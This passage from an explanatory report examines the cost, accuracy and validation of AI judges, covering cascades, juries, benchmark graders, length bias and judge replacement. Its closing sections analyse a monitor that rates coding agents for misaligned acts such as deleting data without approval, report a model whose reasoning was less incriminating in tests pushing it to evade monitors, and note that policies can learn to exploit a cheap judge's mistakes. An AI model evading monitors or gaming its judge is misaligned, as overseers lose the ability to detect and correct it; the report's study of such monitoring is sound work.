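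| Assistants' replies | 48.6% | 63.1% | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.8% | – |
| Long explanations | 68.7% | 69.5% | 71.6% | 67.4% | 65.0% | 55.4% |
| Chat about facts | 62.0% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 65.6% | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Chat in a persona | 56.4% | 57.8% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 57.8% | 72.6% |

Each decision model was compared with three ordinary judges on nine panels, giving 27 comparisons per model. Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. In eight more, any difference was within five points, and the other 11 were inconclusive. The Decider was significantly more accurate in eight and less accurate in five. Any difference was within five points in another five, and the other nine were inconclusive. When the ordinary judges read whole rubrics at once, Jev was less accurate in three comparisons and the Decider in six. The decision models were often not measurably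 worse than the ordinary judges, but with this many inconclusive results, some real differences may have gone undetected.

The price difference is much clearer. Jev judged all nine panels for about 6 cents, compared with $1.80 for Luna, $4.20 for DeepSeek and $20 for Gemini. It took 29 seconds, while the others took between 14 and 105 minutes. The ordinary judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the two decision models, across both ways of reading the rubric. The hypothetical training pass of 232 million tokens would cost about $10 with Jev and $5 with the Decider. The ordinary judges all reasoned before answering. Turning that off would narrow the gap, but the effect on their accuracy is unknown.

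Several panels are poor tests of judging skill. On the assistants' replies, a program that always gave the same answer would score 60.0%, more than Jev or any of the ordinary judges. Only the Decider beat it, and its training data included labels from that benchmark. On the long explanations, knowing only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was enough to score 68.1%, and no judge did significantly better.

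On the learners' essays, most judges were much harsher than the human raters. The raters placed 36% of scores in the top two levels, while Jev and the ordinary judges placed at most 4% there. The Decider came much closer to the raters, but Rao and Callison-Burch could not establish why. Nearly half of the essay labels depend on how the researchers rounded averages that fell halfway between two levels.

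### Why cascades and juries gain so little

A cascade uses a decision model's probabilities to compromise between cheap and expensive judges. The cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive judge, called the fallback. A jury instead has several judges vote on every case. Cascades and juries can both be more accurate than the individual judges in them, but only if those judges make different mistakes.

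Suppose every judge is right on 80 of 100 cases. In the cascade, the cheap judge decides 60 cases and gets 54 of them right. It sends the other 40 to the next judge, though it would have got 26 of those right itself.

| Errors | One judge | Majority of three | Cascade of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the same cases | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Half shared, half unrelated | 80 | 87 | 83 |
| All unrelated | 80 | 90 | 86 |

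When the errors are all on the same cases, the jury is unanimous whenever it is wrong, and the fallback repeats every mistake the cheap judge would have made. When they are unrelated, the fallback gets 32 of the 40 difficult cases right, and 54 + 32 = 86. Compared with using the fallback for everything,

gain = kept cases that only the cheap judge gets right − kept cases that only the fallback gets right.

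In the last row, that is 10.8 − 4.8 = 6.

Different judges often make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven panels with graded scales, and checked the three ordinary judges on the same cases. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have matched, given how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

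In some of these cases, the label may be wrong. On the panels with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed, so some of the judges' answers may have been reasonable even though most raters chose differently. Shared training data is another possible cause. The makers of the Decider used a model from the same family as Luna to label part of its training data, and the other companies do not disclose their training data.

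The cascades added little accuracy. With Jev first, the largest gain over the best single judge was 2.0 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the test data. When they chose the threshold on separate data, the largest gain was 1.5 points, and the cascade did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine panels. Slower reasoning and stronger fallbacks did not change the result much. Once the comparison included the best single judge from both price ranges, the stronger fallbacks added at most 1.7 points. No jury was significantly more accurate than its best member.

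On seven of the nine panels, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best ordinary judge at less than half the cost, and on the chemistry answers it cost only 7% as much. When the ordinary judges read whole rubrics at once, which makes them cheaper, the cascade matched the best one at less than half the cost on only four panels.

Cascades have another weakness in training. They never send the cheap judge's confident mistakes to the fallback judge, so a policy can learn to produce answers that cause those mistakes.

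These findings seem to conflict with an earlier case for juries. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues for the claim that juries of small judges from different companies can reduce bias, and Norman and colleagues cite it for the claim that juries can cut costs. But a jury can reduce one kind of bias without becoming much more accurate. Its members can outvote a model that favours its own answers, but voting doesn't correct an error they all share, such as being too harsh on essays or, like the fourteen judges in the Singapore study, too lenient on programming feedback.

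Juries may also become less useful as models improve. Rao and Callison-Burch cite Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them.

### Does the price of strong judges limit training?

Falling prices are the best reason to doubt that the cost of judging matters, at least for long. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If judging followed the same trend, the $8,000 pass would cost about $615 after one year and $47 after two.

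The developer would have to change judges to get that saving, because costs fall mainly when new, cheap models match old, expensive ones. In its April 2026 price list, OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens for both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4. The price of its small model rose, from $0.15 for GPT-4o-mini to $0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini. Each change of judge can shift the scores, so the developer has to check the new one against human labels, which are not getting cheaper nearly as fast. Half an hour with an oncologist who charges $500 an hour costs more than the whole $240 pass.

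Small judges, including a probe, a set of classifiers and a decision model, have produced useful rewards for a small fraction of the usual cost. But they are not always worth the savings. In the runs that used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policies learned to earn credit they did not deserve.

Longer work to judge could also offset much of the fall in prices. If each request contained a 100,000-token record of an agent's actions instead of 2,000 tokens, the same 800,000 verdicts would cost $12,000 at the lowest price and $400,000 at the highest. That fifty-fold increase would offset about eighteen months of price declines at Epoch AI's rate. Judging all the criteria together would reduce the costs to about $1,200 and $40,000, but a judge is more likely to miss something in a long record.

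The evidence for cheap judges comes mostly from short texts. The longest item on the graded-scale panels in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison had 1,114 words, and PayPal's judge reads a brief, program-generated summary of each session. Fan and colleagues' decision model handled attempts of up to fifty steps, but each step was a line of text from a simple environment.

A probe or a small classifier needs a better judge to learn from, and a cascade needs one to fall back on. When the policy is the best model available, its developers have no better model to use as that judge, at any price. They can still use the policy to grade its own work, which may be good enough where checking an answer is easier than producing it. It does not seem good enough for research proposals, given the leading models' poor results on TASTE, so developers would still need specialists for that kind of work.

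## Judges in use: benchmarks, leaderboards and company practice

Benchmark developers usually have people grade a sample of outputs, check a judge against those grades, and then let the judge grade the rest. The check is informative only if the sample resembles the outputs the judge will grade later.

### How three OpenAI benchmarks checked their graders

OpenAI built three well-known benchmarks of open-ended work. HealthBench tests replies to health conversations, graded on criteria written by physicians. PaperBench tests whether an agent can rebuild the code and results of a machine-learning paper from scratch. GDPval tests professional work, such as making a slide deck or a spreadsheet, that takes an expert seven hours on average. The rows below use different measures, so they can't be compared.

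| Benchmark | Grader | Grader with people | People with each other | Use of the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 0.707 (macro-F1) | 0.681 | Grades all answers |
| PaperBench | o3-mini | 0.83 (macro-averaged F1) | Not given in the main text | Grades the main results |
| GDPval | A model based on GPT-5 | 65.7% | 70.8% | Optional; experts grade the main results |

The HealthBench figures come from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which used the benchmark to test the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Before relying on GPT-4.1 as the grader, the researchers rechecked it by comparing 3,000 of its verdicts with physicians' verdicts. It agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another, as OpenAI had found. But its macro-F1 was about 0.7, which means that the grader and a physician would disagree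 on roughly three verdicts in ten if met and unmet criteria were equally common.

In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 74.4% of 977 verdicts. Their total scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, where full marks are 1. A score for a single answer is therefore very uncertain, although an average over thousands of answers can still be precise if the errors aren't consistently too high or too low. The same paper also tested graders in English on 52 cases from HealthBench's public validation data. The graders' agreement with physicians was only 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 between physicians, the reverse of the usual finding. With 412 criteria, the gap could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the claim that the grader is as good as a physician.

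Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, broke 20 papers down into 8,316 requirements that a grader can pass or fail, with the help of the papers' original authors. A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt. To test possible judges, the researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the verdicts:

| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
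| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

They chose o3-mini because o1 scored one point higher but cost more than twelve times as much. They call o3-mini a reasonable stand-in for a human judge, though less accurate than an expert. The size of that gap is hard to estimate without an agreement rate between two experts.

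The hand-graded attempts may not resemble what agents produce, because the researchers built them from scratch or by modifying the original authors' code. If the judge wrongly passed 17% of unmet requirements, as an accuracy of 0.83 might suggest, a worthless attempt would score about 17%. But the weakest agent in the main experiment scored 2.6%, partly because an attempt automatically fails many requirements if it has no script to run its code. The judge presumably also finds a nearly empty attempt easy to reject. We can't infer from the 0.83 how often the judge errs on an agent that does half the work convincingly, which is the case where a developer would most want to know.

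GDPval has the most cautious developers of the three. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals compare a model's work with another professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took over an hour. The automated grader makes the same comparison for 220 public tasks. Its agreement with a person is the average of

1 − |person's score − grader's score|,

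where a win for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A tie set against a win therefore earns half credit. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score 50% plus half the share of human ties, so if people called a fifth of comparisons ties, it would score 60%. The grader's 65.7% looks less impressive next to that, and so does the experts' 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and similar statistics are less directly applicable because the scores are ordered, but both kappa and Krippendorff's alpha have versions for ordered ratings.

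As on MT-Bench, agreement was highest when competitors were badly matched, in this case when weak models produced work that usually lost to the human's. The researchers connect the lower agreement on OpenAI's own strong models with judges' tendency to favour their own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks for reasons such as the grader's lack of internet access or its ability to run only Python.

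### Do the developers still rely on them?

Patwardhan and colleagues recommend comparison by human experts for GDPval and do not consider the grader a full substitute. The *GDPval* slides for ICLR 2026 still offered the grader as a public service.

OpenAI still reports HealthBench scores but no longer recommends the benchmark for measuring progress. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the model's safety report, says that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models. We should expect this if physicians disagree about many of the criteria, because a better answer then has little room to earn a higher score. OpenAI recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, which it found more predictive of results on its other held-out tests.

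The newer test uses a newer grader, GPT-5.4, to mark answers to 525 tasks, and at least three physicians adjudicated each task, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians. It reports that a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians scored 64.1 on writing and documentation, compared with 32.1 for physicians who had unlimited time but no AI. GPT-5.4 was therefore grading its own answers against those of physicians. Physicians wrote the criteria, which leaves less room for favouritism than an open choice between two answers, but criteria can still be ambiguous.

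Physicians' ratings give some support to this result. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a panel of physicians that compared model answers with answers by other physicians, over 3,500 reviewed responses, and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant higher. The panel assessed a different model on different conversations, so this doesn't validate the GPT-5.4 scores, but it makes the direction of the result more believable.

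### Smaller benchmarks and their acceptance rules

Other medical benchmarks have copied the HealthBench check on a smaller scale. On 50 random cases, *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared its grader's agreement with two physicians against the physicians' agreement with each other.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) set a rule in advance for accepting its grader. Three senior physicians judged 159 answers, and their majority vote served as the correct label. The grader passed if its macro-F1 was no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. This is better than deciding afterwards that a score is good enough, but the second criterion makes it easier for a poor grader to pass when the physicians label fewer answers, because the interval is wider. All 159 answers also came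 from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the check cannot detect a grader that is more lenient towards some models than others.

JHealthBench-L, which compared nine candidate graders, has the most careful rule about self-preference. When the grader and a tested model come from the same developer, JHealthBench-L also reports that model's rank under a second grader.

A further problem for safety benchmarks is that people may disagree about what counts as safe. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle 500 prompts that involve risks to children, such as a request for help in winning a child's trust. A panel of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scores each reply from 1 to 5, and a threshold converts the score into acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers calibrated the panel on labels from 30 parents and a clinical psychologist. When a second parent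 relabelled part of the data, the two parents agreed 78% of the time (kappa 0.525). Only the psychologist labelled some of the categories, so the data can't show how much clinicians would disagree about them.

Seven leading models failed on 2% to 58% of the prompts. Parents' disagreement could hardly explain a gap that wide, but it could easily change the order of two models a few points apart.

### AlpacaEval and the price of a long answer

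A well-known correction to a deployed judge came from AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which a GPT-4 model compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. Developers noticed that long answers tended to win. Against its own usual answers, the same baseline model had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues published a remedy in 2024 in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win from several terms added together:

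log-odds of a win = difference in quality + *b* × tanh(difference in length / its standard deviation) + effect of the instruction's difficulty.

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The tanh function flattens for large values, so adding a thousand words to an answer that is already much longer has little further effect. After fitting the terms, the leaderboard sets the difference in length to zero and averages the predicted probabilities.

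Suppose a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the model wins 60% of its comparisons with the baseline, and *b* is 0.8. Its log-odds are 0.41, of which length contributes 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61. Removing the length term leaves −0.20, or a win rate of 45%, so the model now looks slightly worse than the baseline.

The adjustment narrowed the range of win rates to between 41.9% with concise instructions and 51.6% with verbose ones. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's public votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The public may like long answers too, so the rise suggests that the judge had valued length more than people did.

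The regression assumes that length has no value once the quality term is accounted for. If a model writes longer answers because it covers more of what the user asked, the regression can attribute part of that merit to length and remove it. The adjusted score also predicts how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's, which is an extrapolation if they are always much longer. The adjustment covers only length, so a preference for headings or bullet points remains.

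OpenAI uses a simpler method for HealthBench. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and every further 500 characters cost 2.99 points out of 100, while shorter answers gain at the same rate. This changes which model comes first:

| Model | Average length in characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
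| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

With the length penalty, Astra rises from third to first. It overtakes Terra at any penalty above about 1.7 points per 500 characters. At 1.47, the rate OpenAI uses for HealthBench Professional, Terra would still lead by about 0.3 points. Some penalty is clearly justified because, as OpenAI notes, length can artificially raise rubric scores. The card prints scores with and without the penalty, so readers can see how much the ranking depends on the rate. On HealthBench Professional, Astra comes first with or without the penalty.

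### When only the judge changes

Replacing the judge can change a benchmark's scores even when its questions and answers stay the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, studied two kinds of replacement. They used four Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, to study moving to a larger version of the same model, and four MiniMax models, from M2 to M2.7, to study moving to a newer release. Two other models, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, served as references.

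The judges assessed fixed answers from four human-labeled datasets. LLMBar contains answers designed to mislead a judge. PandaLM and Chatbot Arena contain ordinary comparisons, and Judge's Verdict contains single answers to technical questions, graded on three levels.

| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
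| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

A nearly twentyfold increase in model size raised accuracy by 21.5 points on LLMBar and 6.3 points on Chatbot Arena, but did not clearly improve it on the other two datasets. Of 18 comparisons between successive models in a series, only two remained significant after correction, both for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Successive MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 points on the three pairwise datasets.

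That last result offers little reassurance to a developer whose provider has just released an update, because equally accurate judges can give a model very different scores. Suppose model X deserves to win half of its comparisons, and two judges are each right 85% of the time. If the first judge's errors all favour X and the second's all go against it, X's win rate falls from 65% to 35% when the second judge replaces the first. Real errors are less one-sided, so the usual change is surely much smaller. The study measures judges' accuracy but does not report how far any tested model's win rate moved, so it supports its title less directly than it could have.

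*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared its own judge, tuned to match physicians, with GPT-5.1 on the answers of 11 models. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for every model. A uniform shift like this may leave the ranking intact, but it means that scores from the two judges can't be compared directly. A hospital that requires a minimum score of 60%, for example, could accept or reject the same model depending on which judge graded it.

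The software around the judge can also change the result. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, the largest gain in accuracy was 31.7 points, for the smallest Qwen model paired with GLM-5.1. But the program recorded "A" whenever it could not parse a first-round verdict, and it did not log how often this happened. Some of the gain may therefore come from replacing arbitrary verdicts with readable ones. ClinConsensus counts an unreadable verdict as "not met" and describes the resulting agreement with physicians as a conservative lower bound. It may not be a lower bound, because the rule gives the right answer by luck whenever the criterion is unmet.

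Scores published at different dates are comparable only if the judge, its prompt and the rules for reading its replies stayed the same. This is difficult with hosted models, because a provider can update the model behind a name without telling users and eventually withdraws old versions. Starace and colleagues gave the dated version of PaperBench's judge, o3-mini-2025-01-31, which lets others repeat the grading for as long as OpenAI offers it. They expect better judges to make the benchmark's scores more reliable over time, but scores from a new judge would not be comparable with earlier ones unless somebody regraded the old attempts.

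OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones because policies, graders and datasets change. It therefore prints fresh results for older models beside those for the new one, though it notes that the fresh results may come from later versions of the older models. A developer without access to the old models can keep a few hundred answers with their original verdicts and regrade them at intervals. If more verdicts change than the judge's normal variation between runs would explain, the judge has changed. The developer still needs human labels to tell whether it has improved.

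### Google's advice compared with common practice

In October 2026 Google published advice on checking judges. As Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports it, the advice has three parts:

- Run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary.
- Compare it with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most outputs are good.
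- Use several judges, either one for each criterion or at least two different models on the same output.

Published benchmarks follow the second part best. HealthBench and its successors use macro-F1, which reveals when a judge passes everything. The clinical reasoning benchmark also uses kappa, while GDPval reports agreement without correcting for chance. On the first part, Patwardhan and colleagues averaged three runs of their grader. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is not deterministic but give no measure of the variation in their main results. CAREBench follows the third part by using judges from three companies, but one of the judges, GPT-5.4, also grades its own replies.

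Some of the advice is stronger than the evidence supports. Google suggests that large variation between runs indicates an ambiguous rubric, but Yagubyan's judges also varied when two answers were nearly equal. Google also suggests that consensus between models can help teams notice when evaluation quality deteriorates, without immediate human review. This works if only one judge changes, but not if both make the same mistake, which judges from different companies often do.

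Yang and colleagues recommend a longer list of things to report, including how many verdicts the program could read, how it handled ties, how many verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, and how strongly jury members' errors were correlated. Most of these take almost no effort to record. Neither list includes the judge's separate error rates for each tested system, which Fiedler recommends reporting.

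Agnoli and colleagues corrected for the automatic judge's errors in only one part of their study of Google's overviews. They used a small model to check whether the cited sources supported the overviews' statements, and found it too strict when they compared it with human verdicts on 100 statements. After correcting for its errors, they estimated that 56.7% of cited statements had support. For medical accuracy, they reported GPT-4.1's scores, such as 38.2% of all available points, without correction. They had no clinicians to grade a sample of the overviews, and the physicians' verdicts used to check GPT-4.1 were on other systems' answers.

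### What OpenAI discloses about judges inside the company

AI companies do much of their grading during training, where outsiders can see the least of it. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that improvements to "our grading during reinforcement learning" helped to align the model, and that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. The card's account of this training omits which model assigns the rewards and how often its judgements match those of people.

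In safety tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking read Astra's written reasoning to judge whether awareness of being tested had affected Astra's behaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether work sessions were real or simulated. The sections on these tests don't report how often the judges agreed with human readers, although the first section warns that the judgment depends on interpreting Astra's reasoning and doesn't establish a cause.

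The largest of these exercises also shows why the missing error rates matter. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept the earlier conversation fixed and had both Astra and its predecessor, Sol, produce the next turn. A monitor then rated each turn from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour, such as deleting data without approval. It rated 34 of Astra's turns 3 or higher, compared with 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53%.

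Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but the monitor's errors might. At a false-alarm rate of only 0.05%, about 27 of each model's flags would be false, and the real fall would be from 46 cases to 7, or 85%. Missed cases could instead make the improvement look larger than it was. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 and 85, and almost all of the improvement would disappear.

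The second possibility deserves attention because OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. The card adds that this finding comes largely from tests in which the researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors. Other tests in the card also found Astra better behaved, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

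### Watching real use

OpenAI also runs judges on live conversations. It reported in June 2026 that the share of health replies in which a monitor flagged at least one possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months, on traffic of billions of messages a week. No experiment could reproduce that range of questions or measure how often a problem comes up in ordinary use. Observation at this scale can also reveal failures that benchmark designers did not think of.

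But several things change at once in live use. The model improved over those two months, users may have asked different questions, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the monitor stayed the same or how often it is wrong. If the newer model's errors are more plausible, the monitor may miss more of them. A controlled test can settle such questions by changing one thing at a time, but it uses cases that somebody chose. OpenAI's simulation with coding tasks combines features of both, since it uses real tasks and changes only the model.

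Having people read a random sample of unflagged cases is an impractical way to find rare misbehaviour that a monitor misses. If one turn in a thousand contained serious misbehaviour that the monitor had missed, a reader would have to check about 3,000 turns for a 95% chance of finding at least one example. Planting known cases takes much less work. OpenAI tests its monitor on synthetic examples, which are among the few cases ever to receive its highest severity rating. Such tests can measure how often the monitor catches the kinds of misbehaviour that its developers thought to plant.
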